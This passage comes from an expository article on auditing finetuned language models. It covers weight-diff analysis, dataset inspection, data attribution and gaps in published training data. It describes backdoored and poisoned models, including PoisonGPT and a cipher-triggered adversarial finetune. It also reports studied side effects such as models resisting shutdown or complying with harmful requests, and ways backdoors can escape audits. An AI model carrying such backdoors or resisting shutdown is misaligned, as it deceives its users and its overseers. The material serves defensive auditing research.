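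Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models after unlearning, which is finetuning meant to remove knowledge of a topic. WeightWatch flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books and 95.42% of completions on harmful subjects in another model. In a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36.21%. The false positive rate was at most 1.79%.

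#### How many false alarms to expect

WeightWatch comes with a mathematical bound on false alarms. Suppose the program has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and receives one more from the same source. For any one direction, the new conversation is as likely as each of the others to contain the highest similarity of all n, so the chance that it exceeds the old maximum is 1/n. The chance that it falls below the old minimum is also 1/n. Adding up these chances over t directions gives

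P(false alarm) ≤ 2t/n

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has t = 1,280. The backdoor experiments used 45,000 conversations for calibration and another 5,000 to measure false alarms, so the bound is 2,560/45,001, or about 5.7%. WeightWatch skips the last three layers for numerical reasons, which reduces t to 1,160 and the bound to 5.2%. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1% with all 1,280 directions would take about 256,000 calibration conversations.

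The measured averages were much lower than the bound, between 0.20% and 0.70%. One likely reason is that an unusual conversation falls outside many ranges at once. The bound counts each of those violations separately, but the operator sees only one false alarm. WeightWatch also allows a margin of 0.01 on either side of each range.

The bound assumes that new conversations resemble those used for calibration. A company that calibrated on general chat and then deployed the model in a hospital could see many more false alarms. In tests on two other sources, the false-alarm rates stayed low. They averaged at most 0.39% on multiple-choice exam questions and reached at most 1.3% for any individual model on a different collection of chats.

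#### The need for the base model

An auditor without the base model can apply SVD to the finetuned weights instead of the diff, but the results are much less reliable. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning. The method caught every triggered completion in two models, just under half in two others, and 7% in the last one. Its false positive rate was about 10% on all five, so on the last model it did no better than chance. With the diff, it caught 99% to 100% on every model. The strongest directions of the full weights presumably reflect mostly what the model learned before finetuning.

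Even when the base model is available for comparison, the strongest direction may not be the important one. In one of these five models, the direction that best separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the 12th strongest in its matrix.

A dishonest publisher could also interfere with the subtraction by reordering the model's internal dimensions. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this would make the diff unusually large, which an auditor could notice.

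### Naming the directions

So far, WeightWatch has only detected unusual inputs. To find out what a direction represents, someone has to look at the texts that activate it. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three widely used models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) by comparing each finetuned chat model with its base model.

They ran a million chat transcripts through each model and collected the 30 with the highest and the 30 with the lowest similarity for every direction. They then gave ten from each group to GPT-5.1, which summarised what the transcripts had in common in at most ten words, and counted how often certain keywords appeared in the summaries.

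The models differed considerably. Mathematics or formulas appeared in 5.3% of the summaries for Llama, 2.1% for Qwen and 1.5% for OLMo. Emoji appeared in 2.3% of the summaries for Qwen but at most 0.2% of those for the other two. Zhong and Raghunathan unexpectedly found that all three models had a few directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

Some of these differences also showed up in the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit had therefore identified a real tendency in Qwen that, as far as Zhong and Raghunathan knew, nobody had documented.

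OLMo's finetuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could do a more direct check. They sampled 3,000 examples from its supervised and preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) and had a language model classify them by topic.

| Topic | Share of supervised data | Share of preference data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
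| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Midjourney prompts | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |

The Midjourney result is impressive because the topic makes up only about one in a thousand examples. But the number of directions for a topic is a poor guide to how common it is in the data. Politics was far more common than Midjourney prompts but had no directions, and refusals had more directions than mathematics despite being much rarer.

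Zhong and Raghunathan argue that a model can be trained on data without its behaviour changing much. OLMo was trained on plenty of mathematics but solved only 8.5% of the problems on a standard test of school mathematics, compared with 80.6% for a Llama 3 model. Their argument is plausible, and it would mean that the directions reflect what the model learned better than what it was trained on. But it also makes the check hard to fail, because a match between data and directions supports the method, while a mismatch can be put down to the data having had little effect. The behavioural tests are therefore better evidence.

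The summaries are often uninformative. A typical one for OLMo reads "Multilingual chats; highlighted pieces are word endings or punctuation/garbling." For one Llama direction, two of the ten transcripts, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese politics. The others covered programming, Japanese, a menu and the First World War. The ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. The direction may combine several functions, or the two transcripts about politics may be a coincidence.

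More fundamentally, like any test on chosen prompts, the audit depends on which prompts it includes. If none of the million transcripts contains a backdoor's trigger, the extreme examples won't show what the corresponding direction does. WeightWatch could still flag the trigger when a user later types it, but an auditor would not find the backdoor before release.

### Learning from collections of adapters

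Another approach is to learn what different kinds of training do to the weights. Researchers can train thousands of adapters with known properties, then train a second network to predict those properties from the weights. They can then apply this network to a new adapter without using any text or the base model.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, developed such a network for LoRA adapters. They first had to deal with the fact that many pairs of factors B and A produce the same ΔW. Multiplying the factors out and computing the SVD would solve this, but the full matrix is large. W2T instead uses the QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as perpendicular columns of length 1 (Q) times a small square matrix (R):

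B = Q_B R_B, Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

so that ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ. The matrix in brackets is only r × r, where r is the adapter's rank, and has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW. W2T computes its SVD and uses Q_B and Q_A to convert the small directions back into full-sized ones.

The earlier adapter with B = (1, 2) and A = (3, 4) has rank 1, so its R matrices are the lengths of the factors, √5 and 5, whose product is 11.18. The equivalent adapter with B = (2, 4) and A = (1.5, 2) has lengths 2√5 and 2.5, which also multiply to 11.18. The factors point in the same directions too, so W2T represents both adapters identically. For the larger adapters that Han and colleagues timed, this method was about 93 times faster than applying SVD to the full matrix.

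W2T then turns each pair of directions, together with its strength, into one token and feeds the tokens to a small transformer. One part of the transformer combines the tokens within each matrix, and another combines the results across matrices and layers into a single vector. A final step predicts the adapter's properties from this vector.

Han and colleagues trained it on three collections of adapters, two for the image generator Stable Diffusion and one for Llama-3.2-3B. They tested it on adapters it had not seen:

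| Training data for each adapter | Adapters | Properties to predict | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 photographs of one person | 10,177 | 40 facial attributes | 89.6% | 50.4% |
| One photograph of a bird | 11,788 | 312 bird attributes | 73.7% | 18.3% |
| One short text | 20,000 | 28 emotion labels | 61.3% | 5.7% |

AUROC is the chance that an adapter with a property gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Macro-F1 measures how accurately the network assigns each label, penalizing both missed and false labels, and weights rare and common labels equally.

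The result for faces is good, but the result for emotions is only slightly better than guessing. The emotion adapters may have trained too little for their texts to leave a clear trace, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that language adapters are harder to read than image adapters. Each emotion adapter saw its single text at most four times, whereas each bird adapter trained for at least 100 steps on its photograph.

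W2T's advantage comes mostly from handling the ambiguity between factors, not from its particular design. On the face adapters, networks that read the raw factors reached an AUROC of 49% to 61%. GLNet, an earlier network designed to produce the same output for equivalent factors, reached 89.5%, almost as high as W2T. On adapters for a slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion, W2T worked almost as well as a network trained on that version, but Han and colleagues did not try transferring it to adapters for an unrelated base model.

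The network can also predict behaviour. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 Llama adapters on the same set of school science questions, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. W2T predicted the test accuracy of new adapters with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. But the task was narrow. Since all the adapters had the same training data, the network may mainly be detecting each one's training settings from its weights.

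In a harder test, the network had to match adapters from other tasks after training only on those science adapters. Given an adapter trained on a few examples, it had to find others for the same task in a pool of 1,296. On a ranking score where 100 is perfect, it reached 99 for a harder set of science questions, 88 for Python programs, 51 for yes/no questions and 25 for mathematics problems. Comparing the raw weights worked better for mathematics, with a score of 33.

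Simpler statistics may also contain some information about the data. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the adapter's numbers vary in each type of matrix. The paper reports that this profile depends mainly on the finetuning dataset, even across different base models. It compares only two datasets and two models, so it is unclear how many datasets such a profile could tell apart.

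Some properties have their own direction in the space of adapter weights. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studied about 8,000 rank-1 adapters, each of which makes an image generator draw one particular synthetic face. The paper used linear regression on labelled examples to find the direction that best predicts whether a face is bald. Moving an adapter's weights along this direction made the person's hair recede and then disappear, while the rest of the face stayed much the same. The directions for sex and glasses also worked well, but the one for an oval face had hardly any visible effect.

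This is the closest any of these methods comes to reading a meaning directly from weights, but the word "bald" came from the labels. In both projects, researchers had to decide beforehand which properties to look for, label thousands of adapters that share a base model and format, and train a predictor on them. The predictor can only output those labels, even if none of them describes the most important change.

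A network trained to recognise topics might correctly label the customer-support model "customer support", but that label would leave out that the model now helps with phishing emails. One could presumably train another network to predict changes in refusals, since W2T's accuracy predictions show that labels can describe behaviour as well as data. But someone would first have to suspect that refusals might change. Such networks therefore fall short of WeightDiffQA, which includes questions that nobody anticipated.

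### Parameter decomposition

The directions from an SVD have to be perpendicular to one another, but the changes a model learned need not be. Suppose finetuning taught a layer to do two things. It adds (1, 0) to its output in proportion to how far the input points along (1, 0), which makes the model talk about basketball. It also adds (0, 1) in proportion to how far the input points along (0.6, 0.8), which makes the model's style more formal. Together these changes are

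ΔW = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

The strongest input direction of this matrix is (0.894, 0.447), halfway between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the corresponding output direction is (0.707, 0.707), an equal mixture of basketball and formality. The other input-output pair is also a mixture, so an analyst who examined each pair separately would find neither of the changes the model learned.

Inputs can help to tell these splits apart. If prompts about sport produce the activation (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the formality part's input direction (0.6, 0.8), the layer's change for these prompts is (0.8, 0). This change comes entirely from the basketball part, but both SVD pairs contribute to it. The original split is therefore better in the sense that it needs fewer parts for each prompt.

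Parameter decomposition looks for such splits automatically. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) require the parts to add up to the model's weights. As few parts as possible should be necessary for any given input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. Their method found the correct parts in very small networks whose mechanisms they knew, including one with features in superposition.

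*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small, four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method splits each matrix into rank-1 pieces and allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that overlapping features can have separate pieces. The test for unnecessary pieces is also stricter. For each input, the training procedure searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would most damage the model's output, then adjusts the pieces until the output survives that removal. Many of the resulting pieces had describable roles, and Bushnaq and colleagues could change the model's predictions about emotions by editing pieces by hand.

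Both projects decomposed whole models, and it appears to be an open question whether the approach works on weight diffs. In principle, one could keep the base weights fixed and decompose only ΔW, to find the smallest set of pieces that explains the finetuned model's behaviour on each input. A diff from narrow finetuning might need relatively few pieces. But fully finetuning a popular model with 7 or 8 billion weights produces a diff with over 100 times as many weights as the whole model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

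The procedure would also need text to test the pieces on. If that text never contained a backdoor's trigger, the piece that implements the backdoor would seem unnecessary for every input, and the training would not force the method to separate it from the rest of the diff.

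## What inspecting the finetuning dataset reveals

Reading the finetuning dataset, when it is available, is usually the easiest way to learn about a finetune. The dataset is ordinary text, and training on it produced the weight diff, so the text is evidence about the diff. But the evidence is indirect, because the same examples can change one model a lot and another hardly at all.

### From data to behaviour

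People who read a finetuning dataset usually reason that training rewards the patterns in the dataset, so the finetuned model will produce them. For example, if many answers in the customer-support dataset end with "Is there anything else I can help you with?", a reader would expect the finetuned model to end its answers that way too.

This assumes that the reader has described the pattern correctly. If only the answers about refunds end with that sentence, the real pattern is narrower, and someone who reads only a few conversations could easily miss the condition. The pattern also has to be in the answers, because supervised finetuning computes the loss only on the answer tokens.

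Training pushes the model toward P only to the extent that the base model did not already do it. If the model gives the next token of the desired answer a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. The gradient is −0.98 at p = 0.02 and −0.05 at p = 0.95, so training pushes the logit up about twenty times as strongly in the first case. If the base model already ended its answers with the offer of help, the sentence would be just as common in the dataset but would contribute almost nothing to the weight diff. With preference data, P also has to be more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones for training to reinforce it.

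The last step assumes that training was strong enough to teach P, which depends on the number of examples, the number of passes over them and the step size. It also assumes that other examples don't cancel the effect and that the model generalizes the pattern to users' prompts.

An investigator can check the conclusion by giving both models the same new prompts and comparing their answers. A stronger test is to change the data and retrain. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this for a model that had learned to contradict true statements. Removing training examples that reject false claims reduced this tendency, and so did adding examples that accept true ones. The data contained the cause, but someone reading it would have had to guess that examples of correcting errors would make the model contradict true statements.

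### Searching for "I hope it is correct"

Tulu 3 is an open chat model finetuned from Llama-3.1-8B on a public dataset. Some of the dataset's answers to math problems contain the sentence "I hope it is correct." In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found this pattern and tested whether the model had learned it. This case is useful for comparing ways of reading a dataset because a reader who saw the sentence would easily notice it, but is unlikely to think of searching for it.

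The simplest way to inspect a finetuning dataset is to read a random sample. This gives a good idea of the common topics and formats, but small samples miss rare patterns. For example, if a particular sentence appears in responses to certain kinds of prompts, a reader who saw it a few times would probably take it for a quirk of style and not notice which prompts it goes with.

A keyword search would find every occurrence in seconds, but only for someone who already knows the phrase. Embedding search is more flexible. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, with similar vectors for texts that have similar meanings, and a program ranks the examples by how close their vectors are to the query's. But these vectors mostly capture a text's subject. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while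 their own method returned one that kept repeating itself.

Clustering has the same weakness. It groups examples with similar vectors so that a person can read a few from each group. Clustering 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by ordinary embeddings separated problems about time, money and counting objects, but did not separate different styles of solution. It would therefore probably not isolate the Tulu answers with the odd sentence either.

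A language model can classify every example by a property such as "expresses doubt about the answer". This can detect properties that have no fixed wording, but someone has to choose the property first. To avoid choosing one in advance, researchers can give a language model two collections of text, ask it to propose differences, and have a second model count how often each proposed property occurs in each collection. The collections could be mathematics answers with and without a certain phrase, or answers from two models.

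Language models can miss rare patterns when they propose such hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts and asked a language model to find correlations in the whole set. Whether the model found the hidden ones depended on the order of the texts. It also failed to find the "I hope it is correct" pattern in the Tulu data.

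### Labelling text with sparse autoencoders

Jiang and colleagues found the pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable feature of the text. A language model labels each direction by comparing passages that activate it with passages that don't.

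The model used to inspect the data doesn't have to be the one that was finetuned. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B with an autoencoder of 65,536 features, about 61,500 of which had labels. They ran each text through the model and recorded which features became active anywhere in it. This checks every example for tens of thousands of properties that nobody has to choose in advance.

To find patterns, they looked for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

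NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of examples with feature i and p(i, j) is the share with both. It is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that, out of 10,000 examples, 200 have a certain feature in the prompt, 150 have another in the answer and 120 have both. Chance would predict only 3 with both, so the ratio is 40 and the NPMI is about 0.83. Most high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues discarded pairs whose labels had similar meanings.

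In 10,000 examples from the Tulu data, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answer. Jiang and colleagues read those examples and found that the answers shared a sentence expressing hope. They made further comparisons to identify five properties of the prompt that might trigger the sentence, then wrote new prompts that varied these properties. Tulu 3 had learned to use the sentence, particularly for multi-part problems that included a character. The model also used it on some programming questions, which someone who had read only the mathematics examples would probably not have predicted.

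Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used the sentence. It and Tulu 3 were finetuned from the same base model, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the base model already had the habit, though this seems unlikely. The sentence came from a formatting instruction that Tulu's developers gave to the model that wrote the examples.

The method is also fairly cheap. When Jiang and colleagues compared answers from different chat models, having a language model propose the differences cost two to eight times as much as using an autoencoder. But an autoencoder can only detect features it has learned, and in searches it worked best on text similar to its training data.

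### Projecting examples onto trait directions

Autoencoder features describe the text, but they don't indicate whether the base model would have written something similar anyway. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, proposed a score that takes this into account. It uses a direction v in the base model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). For a training example with prompt x and answer y, the score is

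score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y′ is the base model's own answer to the same prompt, and a is the model's activation for each prompt and answer.

Let v = (0.6, 0.8). One training answer has the activation (2, 1), and the base model's own answer has (2, 0.9). Their projections onto v are 2.0 and 1.92, so the score is the difference, 0.08. In a second example, the training answer has the activation (1, 1) and the base model's answer has (1, −0.5). These project to 1.4 and 0.2, which gives a score of 1.2. The first training answer shows more of the trait, but the second is further from what the model already does, so training on it should change the model more.

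Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this score in *Concept Influence* on four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics solutions with mistakes. They ranked the examples by expected effect on the "evil" trait, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. A language model then rated how evil the finetuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

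Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating on all four datasets. The projections did better than influence functions, a much slower method based on gradients, on the opinions and the medical advice, but they were much less reliable on the mathematics mistakes. A shortcut that leaves out the base model's own answer sometimes failed completely on those mistakes, perhaps because a wrong calculation doesn't look obviously evil, even if training on many of them affects the model's character.

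Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, or 57 seconds with the shortcut, compared with about 1,160 seconds for influence functions. The shortcut also did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by people. Finetuning Qwen2-7B on all of the dataset's English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Finetuning on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. All of these evil ratings are very low on a scale of 100, so the experiment is better evidence that the model needed little of the data than that this selection prevents serious harm.

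### Tracing a behaviour back to examples

If someone has already noticed a change in behaviour, they can ask which examples caused it. This is called data attribution. Let φ be a number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A training step on one example moves the weights by −η∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of that example's loss and η is the step size. To a first approximation, φ changes by

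Δφ ≈ −η ∇φ · ∇ℓ

If ∇φ = (1, −1), an example with gradient (−2, 1) raises φ by 3η, while one with gradient (1, 1) leaves φ unchanged. Influence functions multiply the example's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss) to estimate where the weights would settle given the rest of the data.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied influence functions to OLMo 3 7B, finetuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. This finetuning led the model to give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 45% of the time on a set of mostly unrelated questions. They retrained the model without a fifth of the examples, with 12 runs for each way of choosing which to remove. Removing random examples made hardly any difference. Removing the most influential ones lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the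 least influential ones raised it to almost 55%.

A classifier that scored the examples by how harmful they looked was much worse at identifying the influential ones. Removing the examples it scored as most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it scored as least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. The influence scores also worked best on the model that produced them. An example's influence therefore can't depend on its text alone, and a careful reader who picked out the worst advice would not necessarily find the examples that mattered most.

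In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B was finetuned first on example answers and then on 378,341 preference pairs. After the second stage, it sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time, up from almost never before the second stage.

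Xiao and Aranguri computed a direction for each preference pair by subtracting the base model's average activation on the rejected answer from its average activation on the preferred one. They did the same for each test prompt, subtracting the activation on the answer from before the second stage from the activation on the answer from after it. They then clustered pairs and prompts by how similar their directions were. This revealed several changes that nobody had specified beforehand, including bold headings, longer replies to greetings and the harmful compliance. The pairs associated with the harmful compliance were mostly harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. The problem was clear from reading these pairs, but someone browsing the dataset was unlikely to find them.

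To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked ones, retrained the model and measured the harmful answers again. They compared their ranking with random removal, a gradient-based method and a language model that rated the toxicity of the answers:

| Pairs removed | Random | Gradients | Toxicity ratings | Activation directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 5.13% |
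| 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 3.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 2.86% |

All three rankings clearly beat random removal, which is good evidence that the data caused the behaviour. It is less clear which ranking is best, because the results for random removal vary by up to 1.5 points, more than the gap between activation directions and toxicity ratings at 30,000 pairs. Activation directions are the cheapest, at about $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for toxicity ratings.

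Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate further, to 1.66%. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, so part of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right examples. Both kinds of swap lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by about four points.

### Predicting behaviour from the data

Predicting what a model will do by reading its finetuning dataset is harder than attribution, which starts from a known behaviour. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines this prediction as a separate task, where a method must estimate before training whether a dataset will cause unintended behaviour.

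In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can predict a finetuning dataset's effects by inspecting it. They used automated search to produce small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that look ordinary but give models side effects such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. For 64 of these datasets, 21 machine learning researchers guessed which of eight behaviours each would produce. They picked the intended behaviour in 21% of trials, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A frontier language model picked it in 57%.

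Many of the datasets produced several of the eight behaviours. If naming any of them counts as correct, the researchers were right in 63% of trials and the language model in 86%, but random guessing rises to 50%. Resisting shutdown was a side effect of 67% of the datasets, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about as well as the researchers. Much of the language model's additional score also came from this answer, so the stricter count is more informative. The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so people would probably do better on ordinary data.

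### Auditing with the dataset

Auditors can often use the dataset together with the model. In an auditing game at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) asked teams to find the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) changed the task by also letting auditors query the base model and by not telling them whether anything was wrong with the finetuned one, so false alarms mattered.

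The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that could call various tools and had to give each finetune a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues tested it on eight attacks and five benign finetunes of OpenAI models, with 20 audits of each. Ordinary content filters passed the attack datasets because no single example looked harmful. The table gives the share of attack audits that the auditor detected at three false positive rates:

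| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The dataset was the most useful single tool, especially when the auditor could use what it had read to adapt the safety test, for example by adding a suspected trigger to every prompt. In one attack, the model answered harmful requests only if they were written in a cipher. The auditor would have had no reason to try a cipher without the dataset, but it worked out the cipher from three training examples and sent an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The request confused the base model, but the finetuned model answered it in the same cipher.

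Detection rates at low false positive rates can change greatly with a single false alarm, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign finetunes. With all tools, allowing one false alarm (a 1% false positive rate) raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. Combining audits also improved detection. A second agent that reviewed ten audits, each using only the dataset and questions, detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for single audits.

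Some of the false alarms also had a real basis. A model finetuned on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. As with the customer-support company, nobody had intended this change. The auditor detected such cases better when it could question the models and adapt the safety test as well as read the data.

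## Why finetuning datasets are missing or too large

Egler and colleagues' auditor did best when it could read the finetuning dataset, but most people who examine a published model don't have that dataset. Even when the dataset is available, it may contain millions of examples.

### How often developers publish their data

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Many of the models descend from a few popular ones. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan reported more than 3,000 finetunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives every day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives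 (Fortune, 2026), so the two companies presumably count differently.

Derivatives also include models that nobody trained further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives the example of an IBM model with 18 direct descendants. Five were finetunes, and the other 13 were quantizations, which are copies that store the weights less precisely.

Few model pages name their training data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Of these, 7.1% listed a training dataset and 29.6% named a base model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models, of which 14% disclosed their training datasets.

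These percentages include many models that hardly anyone uses, since fewer than 8% had received even one "like". Jewitt and colleagues took the models with at least one like, added their ancestors, and looked for datasets listed for either the model or an ancestor. They could trace about 26% of these models to an identifiable dataset. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the metadata leaves out datasets that developers mention only in the text of the page.

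Weighting models by downloads gives a higher figure, but it has fallen sharply. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models with disclosed and available training data, compared with just under 40% in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to a shift from early downloads, which were mostly small models for classifying or comparing texts, to recent ones, which include many more large text generators.

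Large developers have not become more open either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a regular assessment of AI companies, last published in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The two scores are not fully comparable because the new edition made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains.

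### Reasons for withholding or losing the data

Some developers regard their data as a trade secret. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. According to SoylentNews, xAI argued that even the sources and sizes of its datasets were secret, because a rival that learned of an important dataset would almost certainly acquire it too. The lawsuit concerns training data in general, but this reasoning is arguably stronger for finetuning data. If the base model is public, a competitor with the finetuning dataset could reproduce the product with a short training run.

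Other developers may not have the right to publish their data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's sources include data from partnerships, users and human trainers. A licence to train on a partner's archive does not necessarily include permission to republish it, and users may have typed medical or financial details into a chat. The same problem affects small finetunes. The developers of Vicuna, a 2023 finetune of the open model LLaMA, released its weights and training code but not the roughly 70,000 conversations they trained it on, which people had shared online. The invented customer-support company would have to remove names, addresses and order histories before it could publish anything, and it has little to gain from doing so.

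Records also get lost as models pass from one developer to the next. Someone may finetune a chat model and publish the result, which a second person finetunes again. An auditor needs the data from both steps to know everything that separates the last model from the first, and either person may have kept no record. These chains can be long. Hugging Face's August report lists Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in forms convenient for finetuning, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Even when a dataset is named, an auditor may be unable to identify it. Jewitt and colleagues could not identify 2,321 of the 12,514 different datasets listed for models in their sample, often because the name was incomplete.

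Merged models are harder still to document. A developer can merge two finetunes of the same base model by averaging their weights:

W_merged = W_base + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two weight diffs. The merge involves no training, so it has no dataset of its own, and the auditor needs the datasets behind both parents. If the developer didn't record the parents, the merged weights alone don't determine them. An entry that changed by 5 could be the average of 4 and 6 or of 1 and 9. Merged models are fairly rare among the most popular ones, though, with 1.3% of downloads in 2025 in Longpre and colleagues' sample.

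Finally, someone who has hidden a behavior in a model has good reason to withhold the data. In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger with PoisonGPT, a version of the open model GPT-J that it altered to give a false answer about the first moon landing and otherwise behave normally. It uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name very similar to the original developer's. Asking for the dataset would not have helped in this case, because the company edited the weights directly instead of finetuning on examples.

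A malicious author could also publish a harmless dataset and claim to have trained the model on it. Nothing on a model page proves that the listed data produced the weights. An auditor could retrain the base model on that data and compare the results, but a moderate difference would not prove that the author lied, because the random seed alone can noticeably change a model's behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning without a fixed dataset

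Supervised finetuning uses a dataset that the developer could publish, but reinforcement learning may not leave one. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way to score answers, and the model writes the answers during training. The tasks, scoring and answers together shape the model, but the answers are usually lost unless the developer saves them.

Many current methods have the model write several answers to the same task and compare each score with the average. For a task x with answers yᵢ and scores rᵢ, the weights move in the direction

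Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log P(yᵢ | x)

where r̄ is the average score. This makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the four factors are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If one of the right answers happens to switch from English to Chinese halfway through, this step makes that more likely too, although neither the problem nor the scoring rule mentions Chinese.

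If the model gets the problem right all four times, every factor is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. Someone who read the list of problems could not tell which ones changed the model, because that depends on what the model could do when it reached each problem.

Tulu 3, the open model that learned to write "I hope it is correct", finished its training with reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Its developers published the prompts and the code, which is far more than most developers disclose. But another run on the same prompts would produce different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random.

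A developer could log every answer with its score, which would be the closest thing to a finetuning dataset. With 16 answers per prompt and ten passes over 30,000 prompts, the log would contain 4.8 million answers from many successive versions of the model. If the scorer is a language model, its scores also depend on its own training data, which an auditor might want to see too.

### Disclosure laws

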